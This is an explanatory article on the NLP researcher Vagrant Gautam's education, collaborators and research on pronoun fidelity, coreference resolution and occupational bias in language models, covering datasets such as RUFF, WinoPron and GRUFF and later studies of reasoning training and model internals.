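# Vagrant Gautam: career and research in natural language processing

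## Education, research posts and collaborators

Vagrant Gautam is a computer scientist and linguist who works in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that builds programs to analyze and produce human language. Gautam studies how language models refer to people, especially with pronouns, and whether tests of these models are valid measures of bias and reasoning. Since September 2025 they have been an independent postdoctoral researcher at the Heidelberg Institute for Theoretical Studies (HITS) in Germany. Before that they studied in Canada, worked in industry on speech recognition, and did their doctoral research at Saarland University in Saarbrücken.

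### Basic concepts

Referring expressions are words that point to someone or something, such as names, pronouns and descriptions like "the surgeon". In their dissertation, *Fair and Faithful Processing of Referring Expressions in English* (2026), Gautam attributes the difficulty of processing these expressions to the fact that the same expression can refer to different people depending on context, and that there are many ways to refer to one person.

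Coreference resolution is the task of working out which person or thing a pronoun or other expression refers to. Gautam illustrates it with a sentence from an older test set: "The cashier told the customer that her card was declined." The grammar doesn't show whose card it was, so readers rely on their knowledge of how shops work. A program gets the example right only if it links "her" to the customer and not to the cashier.

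A pronoun set is all the grammatical forms of one pronoun, such as he/him/his. Neopronouns are newer third-person pronouns that some people use instead of the traditional ones, such as xe/xem/xyr in English. Linguists disagree about whether English third-person singular pronouns form a closed list (he, she and perhaps singular they) or an open one that new forms can join. Gautam includes xe in their experiments to see how language models handle neopronouns. *GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) includes the German neopronouns xier and en in a test of language models.

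Misgendering means referring to a person in a way that conflicts with their gender, such as by using the wrong pronoun or the wrong gendered word, like "sir" or "waitress".

Two kinds of language model recur in Gautam's experiments. An encoder-only model, such as BERT, reads the words on both sides of a gap, because its training consists of filling in words that the developers have hidden at random. A decoder-only model, such as Llama, predicts each word from the words before it. Both kinds assign probabilities to text, which gives researchers a way to test them without putting any question to them. The researcher writes several versions of a sentence that differ only in the pronoun, and checks which version gets the highest score. For a decoder-only model, the score of a sentence with words w₁ to w_N is

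Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

that is, the log probability of each word given the words to its left, summed over the sentence. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are often pieces of words.) An encoder-only model has no left-to-right order to follow. There the researcher makes N copies of the sentence, hides a different word in each, and adds up the log probabilities that the model assigns to the hidden words.

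Models tuned for chat can also answer in free text. But slightly rewording a prompt can change the results a lot, so Gautam generally reports a range of scores across several prompts.

### From Simon Fraser University to Saarland

Gautam became interested in the field during high school in India and Singapore, where they wondered why Google Translate did badly on unrelated languages and on complex sentences. Simon Fraser University's *Love of languages leads to Silicon Valley job* (2019) describes how they went on to a joint major in computing science and linguistics, which few universities offer to undergraduates. By the end of their first year, Gautam was a research assistant in the Phonological Processing Lab of Ashley Farris-Trimble, who studied how children acquire the sounds of speech and how adults represent them mentally. Gautam stayed for three years, apart from eight months as a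 software engineering intern at GE Digital. In their final year, they moved to Maite Taboada's Discourse Processing Lab and wrote programs to study the language of online comments.

Gautam was accepted by several graduate programs but decided to work and save money first. They joined Dialpad, a Silicon Valley start-up, as a computational linguist on the speech recognition team in its Vancouver office.

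Gautam then published *Avengers, Ensemble!* with that team (Gautam, Li and colleagues, 2021). Speech software has to connect a word's spelling with its sound, and English spelling is a poor guide to pronunciation. The team entered three systems in the English part of a shared task, a contest in which teams work on the same problem with the same data. One was a small ensemble (a system that combines several models' predictions) that Dialpad's team already used internally. Another was a well-known off-the-shelf model, and the largest combined these two with further models. All three beat the task's baseline.

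Gautam did their doctorate in the Spoken Language Systems group at Saarland University, under Dietrich Klakow. Their dissertation thanks Klakow for "profound academic freedom", which is reflected in the range of topics they worked on there. Their first paper as lead author was about programs that answer questions by picking the answer out of a given text. Such a program should decline to answer when the text does not contain the answer, and it can be taught this by adding unanswerable questions to its training data. Earlier researchers had paid people to write these questions or had trained models to generate them.

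*A Lightweight Method to Generate Unanswerable Questions in English* (Gautam, Zhang and Klakow, 2023) presents a program that alters answerable questions to make them unanswerable. It either swaps a word for its antonym, so that a question about the largest city becomes one about the smallest, or swaps one named entity for another. The program needs no training and runs on older tools: a part-of-speech tagger, a database of word relations and a program that spots names.

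With BERT-large as the model, the new data raised the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on the SQuAD 2.0 benchmark by 1.6 points over the previous best method. Human judges also rated the questions higher for relatedness and readability. On a second benchmark, TydiQA, the gain was 9.3 points, but that was over a model that got no extra questions. The 1.6-point gain is therefore better evidence for the paper's main argument, that the rival methods' results did not justify their complexity.

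Two collaborations likewise tested whether a popular technique works for the reasons people give. In *The Impact of Demonstrations on Multilingual In-Context Learning*, Zhang, Gautam and colleagues (2024) ran five models on nine datasets covering 56 languages. They found that the benefit of putting solved examples into a prompt varies widely, and that a carefully written template often removes this benefit. In *What explains the success of cross-modal fine-tuning with ORCA?*, García-de-Herreros, Gautam and colleagues (2024) switched off parts of ORCA, a method for adapting language models to other kinds of data. They found that training its separate input component did not help with two-dimensional data, and that fine-tuning the model itself mattered most in four of six datasets.

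### The dissertation and its date

Gautam gives two reasons for returning to the old subject of reference. First, older systems had a separate component for choosing the right referring expression, but a large language model now does everything at once, so researchers have to pose the problem differently. Second, NLP researchers routinely treat names and pronouns as labels for people's gender or race, assuming a one-to-one match that sociolinguists have long disputed.

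The dissertation puts four questions:

- How valid is it to use names and pronouns as stand-ins for social categories such as gender?
- How can researchers measure stereotypical bias in the way NLP systems resolve references?
- Can large language models overcome their stereotypes and refer to people correctly?
- When they do refer correctly, are they reasoning about reference or just repeating words?

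The first pair belongs to what Gautam calls fairness, which means that systems work for everyone and can handle many kinds of variation in how people speak and write. The second pair belongs to faithfulness, which here means referring to people in a way that agrees with the information in the text. There is an old argument about whether expressions themselves refer or speakers use them to refer. For practical purposes, Gautam treats reference as a relation between words and people, because they do not want to attribute a speaker's intentions to NLP systems.

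Three papers from 2024 form the core of Gautam's research. One criticizes the use of names as a proxy for social categories, another introduces WinoPron, a dataset for coreference resolution, and the third introduces RUFF, a dataset for testing whether a model keeps using the pronoun given for a person. Germany's Federal Ministry of Education and Research funded part of this work through the SLIK project.

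Gautam's doctorate is a Doctor of Engineering (Dr.-Ing.) from the Faculty of Mathematics and Computer Science. HITS and the university disagree about when Gautam earned it. HITS announced Gautam's arrival on September 29, 2025, in *Fair and Faithful Language Processing*, and wrote that they had already earned a PhD. The title page of Gautam's dissertation gives the year 2025 but lists the colloquium, the oral examination, as January 9, 2026. The university's record is the better authority, so HITS described the PhD as complete a little over three months early.

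Ingmar Weber chaired the examination board, and Klakow, Vera Demberg and Rachel Rudinger reviewed the thesis. Rudinger led the 2018 work on Winogender Schemas, a test set whose flaws Gautam and colleagues tried to fix with WinoPron.

### The post in Heidelberg

The physicist and SAP co-founder Klaus Tschira and his foundation set up HITS in 2010 as a private, non-profit institute for basic research in the natural, mathematical and computer sciences. Its Independent Postdoc Program is for researchers who have finished a doctorate but don't yet lead their own group. Fellowships last two years, and HITS can extend them to three after a positive evaluation. Fellows run their own projects while working with the institute's group leaders, and HITS encourages high-risk projects with high potential gain.

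Fellowship candidates must not have done research at HITS before, apart from brief visits, and their main line of work must not come from a collaboration with one of its group leaders. They must also have a doctoral degree or an equivalent qualification when the fellowship begins. Gautam, who started before the colloquium, may have been admitted on an equivalent qualification.

Gautam is the program's third fellow, after an astrophysicist and a computational chemist. According to the announcement, they will collaborate closely with the institute's NLP group. HITS's *NLP Group* page also reports their arrival, and older items on that page name Michael Strube as the group's leader. Gautam was still at the institute in June 2026, when *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) listed HITS as Gautam's affiliation and the Klaus Tschira Foundation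 as their funder.

### Collaborators

Klakow is Gautam's most frequent co-author. The dissertation lists twelve papers from the doctoral years, three that form its core and nine others, and Klakow co-wrote ten of them. The two continued to work together after Gautam's doctorate, writing the June 2026 paper on how models select pronouns internally with two other Saarland researchers, Katharina Trinley and Jesujoba Alabi.

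Anne Lauscher, of the Trustworthy AI Lab at the University of Hamburg, is the only person besides Gautam who worked on all three core papers, and she also worked on the 2026 German pronoun study. Lauscher and Gautam both contributed to *Aligned Probing* (Waldis, Gautam and colleagues, 2025), a study of toxic language in more than 20 models. It found that models whose internal states carried more information about a prompt's toxicity produced less toxic text in reply. Gautam describes their own role in the study as advisory.

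Gautam's work on fairness concepts owes most to Arjun Subramonian, whom Lawfare's contributor page lists as a doctoral candidate in computer science at the University of California, Los Angeles. The two share four papers from 2023 to 2025, on intersectionality, names, the word "democratization" and tests for misgendering. Os Keyes wrote the paper on names with them and Lauscher and, according to Gautam, contributed a philosopher's perspective. Tech Policy Press's contributor page lists Keyes as a postdoctoral fellow in political science at the University of Massachusetts Lowell who researches data, gender and the politics of trans medicine. Zeerak Talat, a Chancellor's Fellow in the School of Informatics according to the University of Edinburgh's staff page (2025), worked with Subramonian and Gautam on the "democratization" paper. Gautam writes that they would not be half the scientist they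 are without Lauscher, Subramonian, Talat and Vlad Niculae. Niculae is the only one of the four with whom Gautam has not published.

Marius Mosbach, another collaborator from Saarland, was a doctoral student under Klakow, according to Mosbach's old homepage. Mosbach is now at McGill University and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, according to Underline's speaker profile. Mosbach worked on the multilingual prompting and ORCA papers, then led a larger project on whether research into the inner workings of language models affects the rest of NLP. For *From Insights to Actions* (2024), Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues built a citation graph of more than 185,000 papers and surveyed 138 people in the field. Gautam led the hand annotation of 556 papers. They found that other researchers often cite work on models' inner workings and say they build on it, but that the most influential papers outside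 the subfield tend to cite its findings without relying on them.

In Heidelberg, Gautam has begun to publish with Jakob Schuster and Katja Markert, both of Heidelberg University. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) examined how the stated source of a claim affects a model's choice between conflicting answers.

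## Tests of pronoun use and occupational bias

Gautam holds that once a text has given a person's pronoun, a language model should keep using it for that person, even after the text mentions other people. Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024) call this ability pronoun fidelity in *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*. Earlier tests mentioned only one person at a time. A model can pass such a test by repeating the only pronoun in the text, so a high score is weak evidence that it has connected the pronoun with the person. The paper argues that these tests can make models look better than they are.

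### The pronoun fidelity task

The task has a formal definition. An introduction sentence i(eₐ, pₐ) ties a person eₐ, such as an accountant, to a pronoun pₐ. A distractor d(e_b, p_b) is a sentence that ties a different person to a different pronoun, so eₐ ≠ e_b and pₐ ≠ p_b. D is the set of distractors, which can be empty. Last comes a task sentence t(eₐ, p), which returns to the first person and has a gap p where the pronoun should go. The model should maximize

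P[ t(eₐ, p = pₐ) | i(eₐ, pₐ), D(e_b, p_b) ]

that is, the probability of the task sentence with the original pronoun in the gap, given all the sentences before it.

In the paper's main example, the introduction is "The accountant had just eaten a big meal so her stomach was full." The next sentence introduces a second person, "The taxpayer needed coffee because their day had started very early." Another sentence uses "their" again to describe the taxpayer's poor sleep. The task sentence returns to the accountant, who "was asked about ___ charges for preparing tax returns". Taxpayers don't charge for preparing tax returns, so the blank must refer to the accountant, and the only correct answer is "her".

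If the model answers "their", it has made a distraction error by repeating the taxpayer's pronoun. If it answers "his", and also picks "his" when given the task sentence alone, it has made a bias error by returning to its default for accountants instead of following the introduction. The answer "xyr" would be wrong for some other reason.

### How RUFF is built

RUFF, the dataset for this task, covers 60 occupations, each paired with a participant, such as the taxpayer for the accountant. For every occupation, the team wrote one task sentence in each of three grammatical cases: nominative ("she"), accusative ("her" as an object) and possessive ("her charges"). This gives 180 task templates. The four pronoun sets are he, she, singular they and xe.

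The introductions and distractors come from a set of general sentences about topics such as hunger, tiredness and mood. These sentences fit any occupation, and several in a row still read as a story, unlike sentences such as "He is an accountant". There are ten possible introductions for each grammatical case. If the introduction describes something pleasant, the first distractor describes something unpleasant, or the reverse, but it can't be the direct opposite of the introduction. This leaves four templates and three unused pronoun sets for the first distractor. Further distractors describe the same person as the first distractor and use the remaining templates.

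| Distractors | Calculation | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 × 10 × 4 | 7,200 |
| 1 | 7,200 × 4 × 3 | 86,400 |
| 2 | 86,400 × 4 | 345,600 |
| 3 | 345,600 × 3 | 1,036,800 |
| 4 | 1,036,800 × 2 | 2,073,600 |
| 5 | 2,073,600 × 1 | 2,073,600 |

The total is about 5.6 million. For the experiments, the team drew three random samples of 2,160 instances for each number of distractors. Two people, one of them a co-author, each filled in 600 gaps and made one mistake, an accuracy of 99.8%.

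### Results from 2024

Gautam and colleagues tested 37 model variants from nine families, with between 11 million and 70 billion parameters. The largest was Llama-2-70B, so the results are now dated.

The team first gave the models the task sentences alone, which have no correct answer, and every model chose he/him/his most often. When the team added an introduction, every model beat the 25% expected from guessing, and MosaicBERT, a small encoder-only model, reached 95%. Accuracy was highest for he/him/his, significantly lower for she/her/her, and lower again for singular they and xe. OPT and Pythia models with fewer than 2.7 billion parameters did worse than guessing on xe, while the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 got 96% of the xe items right.

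A single distractor then cut accuracy by 34 percentage points on average. With more distractors, decoder-only models kept getting worse, and Llama-2-70B scored 0.37 with five. Encoder-only models did worst with one distractor and then partly recovered. MosaicBERT, which has 137 million parameters, scored 0.87 with five. The paper offers two possible reasons for the gap but tests neither. Reading in both directions may help encoder-only models relate the two mentions of the accountant, and next-word prediction may make decoder-only models favor recent words.

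To separate distraction from bias, the team compared each wrong answer with the distractor's pronoun and with the model's choice for the task sentence alone. They excluded cases where these two pronouns were the same. For example, if a model's default for accountants is "his" and the taxpayer also uses "his", a wrong "his" could come from either source. Distraction or bias accounted for 74% to 93% of the remaining errors. In decoder-only models, distraction's share grew with each added distractor and leveled off just below 85%. In encoder-only models, distraction's share shrank and more of the errors were returns to the default. "Bias" is a slightly loose term here, since a model's default can depend on the wording of one template as well as on a stereotype about the job.

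### Shortcuts and artificial sentences

A program can get every RUFF item right by returning the first pronoun in the text, because the introduction always comes first. Some task sentences also contain words that reveal the answer. For example, "mop" occurs with "janitor" far more often than with "child", so a model could link the gap to the janitor by word association.

Gautam and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say that RUFF gives a very generous estimate of what models can do. They ask others to use it only for evaluation, not for training or as solved examples in a prompt. They also note that the design allows other sentence orders, which would close the loophole. Gautam (2026) later wrote in *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models* that zero-shot evaluation, which uses no solved examples in the prompt, prevents this kind of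 shallow copying.

"Prevents" seems too strong. Without examples, a model can't learn the rule from the prompt, but it could still have a general preference for early words. This matters mostly for the high scores. A model that followed the rule would get 100%, so the rule can't explain Llama-2-70B's 37%. It could explain part of MosaicBERT's 87%. The 2024 paper doesn't establish whether encoder-only models recover because of word position or by using the context.

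Another objection is that the sentences are artificial and the answers are mostly forced choices. For 29 of the 37 variants, the team only compared probabilities. In ordinary writing, a model could avoid the problem by repeating "the accountant". The team's reply is that it needs the control. Sentences from real texts often fit only one occupation, and some become ungrammatical with singular they, so researchers can't swap the people and pronouns while keeping everything else the same. The other eight variants were models that answered a prompt in their own words, and their accuracy also fell with distractors. (Probability-based and generation-based tests can still disagree, as Subramonian, Gautam and others found in 2025.)

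Tests on natural text have had more mixed results. For *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) had 100 people write 640 short texts, each about one main person. In April 2025 they told GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite the texts in a journalistic or humorous style. When a text used "he" or "she", the models misgendered the person in under 5% of cases. When it used "they" or no pronoun, the models often added a gendered one, usually in line with stereotypes. But ProText is more lenient than RUFF, because it accepts "they" as a replacement for "he" or "she". It also doesn't test what happens when a text mentions another person with a different pronoun, which is Gautam's main concern.

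### WinoPron

RUFF took nearly all its occupations and participants from Winogender Schemas, Rudinger's test set for gender bias. *WinoPron* (Gautam, Steuer and colleagues, 2024) reported several faults in that set. Of its 120 templates, 89 had a nominative pronoun, 27 a possessive and only four an accusative, yet researchers treated all forms of a pronoun as equivalent. Also, 17% of the sentences needed rewording for singular "they", which takes "were" instead of "was".

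Some pairs of templates also broke the set's rules. The two sentences in a pair should be identical up to the pronoun, so that only the ending shows whom it refers to. But in one pair, a counselor disclosed something to a patient in the first sentence, and the patient disclosed something to the counselor in the second. The pronoun referred to the speaker both times, so a program that always picked the first person mentioned would get both right.

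WinoPron has 360 templates, 120 for each grammatical case, which make 1,440 sentences when filled with four pronoun sets. All nine systems the team tested scored lower on WinoPron than on Winogender, by an average of ten F1 points.

Accusative pronouns were the hardest for every system. FLAN-T5-xl, one of the two best models, resolved 94.3% of nominative pronouns correctly, 89.3% of possessive ones and 81.9% of accusative ones. Gautam and colleagues suggest this is partly because "him" appears about half as often as "he" or "his" in large training corpora. They also mention quirks of their dataset as a possible cause.

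The paper proposes a measure of bias designed to separate prejudice from a general inability to resolve pronouns. It counts only pairs of sentences that a system can resolve with at least one pronoun set. If the system fails on the same pair with another pronoun, the pronoun is probably the cause. Choosing the occupation in both sentences counts as a positive bias between that pronoun and the job, and choosing the participant in both counts as a negative one.

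When the team applied this to two sizes of SpanBERT, an encoder-only model, the biases for different forms of the same pronoun hardly overlapped. The smaller model had a positive bias between "manager" and "them" but a negative one between "manager" and "their". This is a problem for studies that test one form, such as "she", and draw conclusions about the whole pronoun set. WinoPron has only one set of templates per occupation, so it can show that a system is biased but not that it is unbiased. Systems can also use the same word-association shortcuts on WinoPron as on RUFF, so Gautam and colleagues call it inappropriate for testing reasoning.

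### Job recommendations in three languages

In RUFF and WinoPron, the text determines the answer. *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (Forcada Rodríguez, Perez-de-Viñaspre and colleagues, 2025), which Gautam co-wrote, examines a more open question. In its prompts, a user says a friend has lost their job and may have to return to their home country, and asks what work the friend could look for. The prompts cover 25 home countries, four pronoun sets and three languages (English, Spanish and German).

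The team tested five Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each model, language and current country of residence, they used three prompt wordings and repeated every combination 50 times, which gives 3 × 4 × 25 × 50 = 15,000 prompts. The 20 such runs used 300,000 prompts in total. The team tested only the two Llama 3 models in Spanish and German. They sorted the suggested jobs into 22 categories and measured how far the results were from an equal distribution across groups.

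All the models showed gender and country bias, and the two compounded each other. Llama 3 and Latxa, a version of Llama 2 trained further on Basque, often suggested low-status, stereotypically female jobs for women and non-binary people from countries such as Costa Rica and Morocco, and high-status jobs for men from Western countries. These patterns persisted even when a model looked fairly balanced on gender alone or country alone. The two models with instruction tuning (training to follow users' requests) were the least biased.

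The team had expected Latxa, a Basque language model, to show weaker gender associations because Basque has no grammatical gender or gendered pronouns. Instead, with the United States as the country of residence, Latxa's bias scores were up to four times as high as Llama 2's. Latxa was built from a mostly English model and prompted in English, which complicates the comparison.

The study's weak point is its standard of fairness. Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues treat an equal distribution as unbiased, but concede that a society may not need as many architects as teachers, and that countries' needs differ. They also say that the best response might be to ask about the friend's qualifications first. Treating otherwise identical friends unequally is still hard to defend, whatever the right mix of jobs is. The team thinks that people shouldn't ask language models for this kind of advice, but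 that researchers should study the practice because people do ask.

### GRUFF and grammatical gender

English nouns like "vet" don't mark gender, so a model has to get the pronoun from the introduction. German marks gender on both the article and the noun, as in "der Tierarzt" for a male vet and "die Tierärztin" for a female vet. Mewes and colleagues built GRUFF, the German version of RUFF, to test whether these extra cues make pronoun fidelity more robust.

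GRUFF uses the same 60 occupations, now in four grammatical cases. Besides masculine and feminine forms, it has two gender-neutral noun systems, as in "de Tierarzte" and "dier Tierarzt\*in", which the main experiments pair with the neopronouns en and xier. The team wrote more than half of the 240 task templates from scratch because translations from English were often unnatural. They tested four encoder-only and three decoder-only models. Mewes and colleagues say they left out chat models, but all three decoder-only models they list are instruction-tuned.

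Without any introduction, the models matched er to masculine nouns and sie to feminine nouns almost perfectly. They almost never produced a neopronoun unless an introduction had supplied it. Distractors still sharply reduced accuracy for all four pronoun sets, even though the task sentence repeats the gendered noun just before the gap. In most errors, the models repeated the distractor's pronoun. The extra gender marking may have helped a little, since three of the four encoder-only models made their largest share of distraction errors with two distractors, whereas in English such models had done worst with one.

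Averaged over zero to five distractors, fidelity was about 67% for er, 63% for sie, 67% for xier and 23% for en. The differences between er, sie and xier were not statistically significant. The result for er and sie differs from English, where "he" did significantly better than "she". The figure for xier is much less certain, because its standard deviation was about 30 points. En may have scored low because it is also a very common German verb ending, so models may not treat it as a pronoun.

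Mewes and colleagues argue that German shows less bias because it marks gender more often. The English phrase "the vet" doesn't indicate gender, so a model that loses track of the introduction can only rely on its default for vets. "Die Tierärztin" states the gender again, which leaves less room for a stereotype. This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't isolate the cause, since the German and English tests used different models and many different sentences.

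Mewes and colleagues cite the job study's finding that prompts in Spanish, which marks gender more than English does, led to less bias. But the study also found that German prompts, like English ones, often made gender and country inequalities worse. It attributed the Spanish result to speakers usually dropping pronouns, so a model may give them less weight. Gender marking probably helps less with job recommendations than with other tasks because the text contains no right answer for the model to recover.

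GRUFF has the same limits as RUFF, and its team gives the same defense. The team also asks readers to use the scores to diagnose models, not to judge what is correct German. German speakers have no consensus on gender-neutral forms, and some non-binary speakers use *dey* or no pronoun at all.

### Newer models

No results for the frontier models of 2026 on RUFF, WinoPron or GRUFF appear to have been published. One reason may be Gautam's policy on test data. The RUFF and WinoPron teams avoided commercial models whose providers didn't guarantee to keep the test data out of future training. They also advise caution with any model trained after the datasets came out (March 2024 for RUFF and August 2024 for WinoPron), because its training data may include the answers. Gautam's 2026 tests of reasoning models also used only open models.

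The most recent RUFF scores come from the study of model internals by Trinley and colleagues, who tested ten open models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 families. All ten lost accuracy when one distractor was added, by 20.5 points on average. That is less than the 34-point drop in 2024, but this version of the test left out xe and offered the pronouns as multiple-choice options. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 93.2% to 82.0%, while the similarly sized Llama-3.1-70B fell from 90.4% to 48.8%. Because models of the same generation differ this much, the older scores are a poor basis for predicting how a current frontier model would do.

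## Whether models reason about pronouns or repeat what they read

In the 2024 tests, a single distractor sentence cut accuracy by 34 points. Gautam and colleagues inferred that the models had probably not been reasoning even when they answered correctly. A distractor about a taxpayer should cause errors in a model that copies recent pronouns, but not in one that connects "her" with the accountant.

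Gautam and colleagues also object to the word "reasoning". They use it throughout their paper, in line with other work in the field, but call it inaccurate in the discussion section. People use the word for humans, whose language is connected to the real world, and the researchers argue that language models lack this grounding. They find it more accurate to say that decoder-only models tend to repeat recent examples of the same kind of word.

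If a model handled distractors well, that would be evidence against the claim about repetition. Test results can't settle the claim about grounding, because a model could get every item right and still have no connection to the world. It is easier to test for reasoning in a narrower sense, where a model works out whom a pronoun refers to and uses that link to answer. Gautam's later experiments mostly concern this narrower sense.

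All of these experiments used open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The newest of these models date from 2025, so they are older than the strongest models of late 2026.

### The case for a general ability

The opposing view is that models can learn general reasoning by practicing on maths and code. A model that has learned to try an approach, check it and backtrack might do the same with pronouns. One reason to expect this, Gautam notes, is that a pronoun refers to a person much as a variable in a program refers to a value.

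There are two main ways to train such models. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and gets a reward for correct answers. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate worked solutions, often from a stronger model (called distillation).

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open-weight models and found that most of those that did well at maths had not improved much elsewhere. They then trained one model, Qwen3-14B, on the same maths problems in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by imitation of worked solutions. On tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions in a conversation, reinforcement learning raised the model's average score from 45.7 to 53.2, while imitation cut it to 21.1. But imitation raised the average on reasoning tasks outside maths from 30.2 to 45.3.

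Later work found more benefit from imitation. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained the same base model on about 20,000 worked maths solutions. Its scores outside maths first fell and then recovered, so short training runs can understate the benefit. After eight passes through the data, its score on a graduate-level science test had risen from 44.1% to 63.3%. Training on solutions to a toy arithmetic game also raised the science score, to 53.0%. This is good evidence for a general skill, since the game involves no science. Weaker models gained little and mostly became wordier.

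*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning on maths raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on twelve general reasoning tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Training the model to imitate solutions worked about as well once it saw as many solutions as reinforcement learning had used, and better when the solutions came from a suitable mix of two models. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning preserves a better balance of skills, but that absolute gains outside maths remain limited.

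None of these studies set out to test pronouns.

### Gautam's test of reasoning training

In their single-author paper of March 2026, Gautam compared six pairs of models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Each pair consists of an original Qwen or Llama model and a version of it that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled from its reasoning model R1. For the distillation, DeepSeek used 600,000 examples of reasoning in maths, code and logic, plus 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation.

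Three of the datasets test coreference resolution and three test pronoun fidelity.

| Dataset | Task | Material | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | Coreference | Wikipedia passages | 2,000 |
| KnowRef-60K | Coreference | Natural sentences, partly altered | 3,060 |
| WinoPron | Coreference | Sentences by researchers | 1,440 |
| MISGENDERED | Fidelity | A name with its pronouns, then a gap | 3,300 |
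| RUFF, no distractors | Fidelity | Sentences by researchers | 2,160 |
| RUFF, one distractor | Fidelity | Sentences by researchers | 2,160 |

That makes 14,120 items. Gautam gave each one to twelve models in five prompt wordings, collecting 847,200 answers. A program scored them all, and Gautam and a second annotator each checked 720 by hand, agreeing on 86%.

Accuracy rose significantly on all six datasets, by an average of 31% in relative terms (equivalent to a rise from 40% to about 52%). The distilled models still ended just above chance on the datasets where Gautam could calculate a chance baseline. Accuracy was on average 20 points lower on pronoun fidelity than on coreference resolution, and a distractor still reduced pronoun fidelity.

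Gautam concludes that training in formal reasoning transfers to pronouns. They contrast this with their 2024 attempt to get the same benefit from prompting alone. When Gautam and colleagues told FLAN-T5-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, to think step by step, its accuracy fell. The model often answered immediately instead of writing out any steps, and then sometimes gave a different final answer.

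Instruction tuning is an important confound in the 2026 result. Five of the six original models had none, although Gautam's prompts were requests. Distillation taught these models both to answer questions and to reason, and either skill could have raised their scores. Llama-8B, one of the five, improved by 68% in relative terms. Llama-70B, the only original model with instruction tuning, gained less on coreference resolution and got worse on MISGENDERED and on RUFF without distractors.

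DeepSeek has not released its distillation data, so Gautam could not repeat the training on better-matched models. Instead, they compared the Qwen originals with existing instruction-tuned versions. Distillation helped much more than instruction tuning alone on coreference resolution, but less on pronoun fidelity.

The evidence for transfer is reasonably good for coreference resolution but weak for pronoun fidelity, where better instruction-following could explain the whole gain. No test has the distilled models answer without writing steps first, either, so it is hard to tell whether the training or the extra text helped.

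### What written steps can show

Among the hand-checked answers, ambiguous and incomplete ones almost disappeared after distillation. In 116 cases a wrong answer became right, and Gautam judged the written steps plausible in 78% of them.

Even if a reader finds the steps plausible, that doesn't establish that they produced the answers. The model may have relied on something else, such as a stereotype about a name, and still written steps that would justify its answer. A researcher could test this by changing the steps and seeing whether the answer changes. Gautam didn't do this, and acknowledges that people's impressions of such texts differ substantially from what models rely on.

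In one of their examples, the model's answer was correct but its reasoning was wrong. The prompt gave Keith's pronouns as co/co/cos, and the model had to supply the pronoun in a sentence about convincing Keith to go out with friends. It wrote that "co" probably meant a couple of people, and that Keith might want the company of a couple of close friends. It then answered "co".

### Three mechanisms inside the models

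Trinley and colleagues looked for causes inside the models. Suppose a text uses "they" for a technician and then "she" for a customer, and the model must choose a pronoun for the technician. The team tested three hypotheses about how it chooses:

- **Binding:** the model has tied "they" to the technician and retrieves the pair, so it answers "they".
- **Recency:** the model copies the latest pronoun, so it answers "she".
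- **Stereotype:** the model associates technicians with men, so it answers "he".

Any of these could lead to a given answer, so the team intervened in the model's processing. The method works like this:

1. Run the model on a base text and stop at one layer, which is one of the successive stages of processing. The model's internal state at that point is a long list of numbers.
2. Run it on a source text with a different pronoun for the technician, and record its state at the same layer.
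3. Replace part of the base state with the matching part of the source state, and let the model finish.
4. Check whether the answer changes to the one that the hypothesis predicts.

For example, the technician might be "they" in the base text and "she" in the source text, while the customer's pronoun and the stereotypical pronoun are both "he". If the swap changes the answer to "she", the swapped part carries the binding. The team built three datasets of 14,400 items each, so that each hypothesis could be distinguished from the other two in at least one dataset.

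Trinley and colleagues used a training procedure to search for the part of the state to swap. They found usable parts for all three mechanisms in each of six models, and no mechanism was dominant across models. The parts for binding and stereotype overlapped, perhaps because both tie a pronoun to an occupation, while the part for recency was separate. A successful swap shows that the information is there and can change the answer, but not how much the model normally relies on it.

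To estimate this, the team combined the three mechanisms in a simple formula and fitted it to the behavior of ten models. For each candidate pronoun a, the score is

score(a) = w_G · [a = g] + w_R(r) · [a = r] + w_S(s) · [a = s]

where g, r and s are the pronouns that binding, recency and stereotype predict. Each bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise, and the weights w reflect how strongly each mechanism counts. The scores are then converted into probabilities for "he", "she" and "they".

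The similarity between the mixture's predicted probabilities and the models' actual probabilities ranged from 0.91 to 0.995. Removing recency and stereotype together usually lowered it the most, as in Qwen2.5-7B, where it fell from 0.915 to 0.700. Removing binding often made little difference, and in OLMo-2-13B the similarity rose from 0.953 to 0.975. Trinley and colleagues conclude that models rely mainly on recency and stereotype.

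This is the most direct evidence that many of the answers come from repetition, but the measure is lenient. For Llama-3.1-8B, stereotype alone reached 0.932, compared with 0.970 for the full mixture. The formula also gives binding a single weight but gives recency and stereotype each a separate weight for every pronoun, which may account for some of their advantage.

Another experiment suggests that a model can have the information it needs for the right answer but copy a recent pronoun instead. The team switched off individual attention heads, the components that move information between words. In Qwen2.5-7B, switching off one head that copied recent pronouns raised accuracy from 46% to 90% on 50 test examples.

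Even binding may be a modest form of reasoning. Trinley and colleagues call it the desired behavior in some sense, but note that it comes from words appearing together in the introduction and might fail on trickier texts. Their tests used at most one distractor and excluded reasoning models, which make different kinds of mistakes and may work differently internally.

### Repetition and conflicting sources

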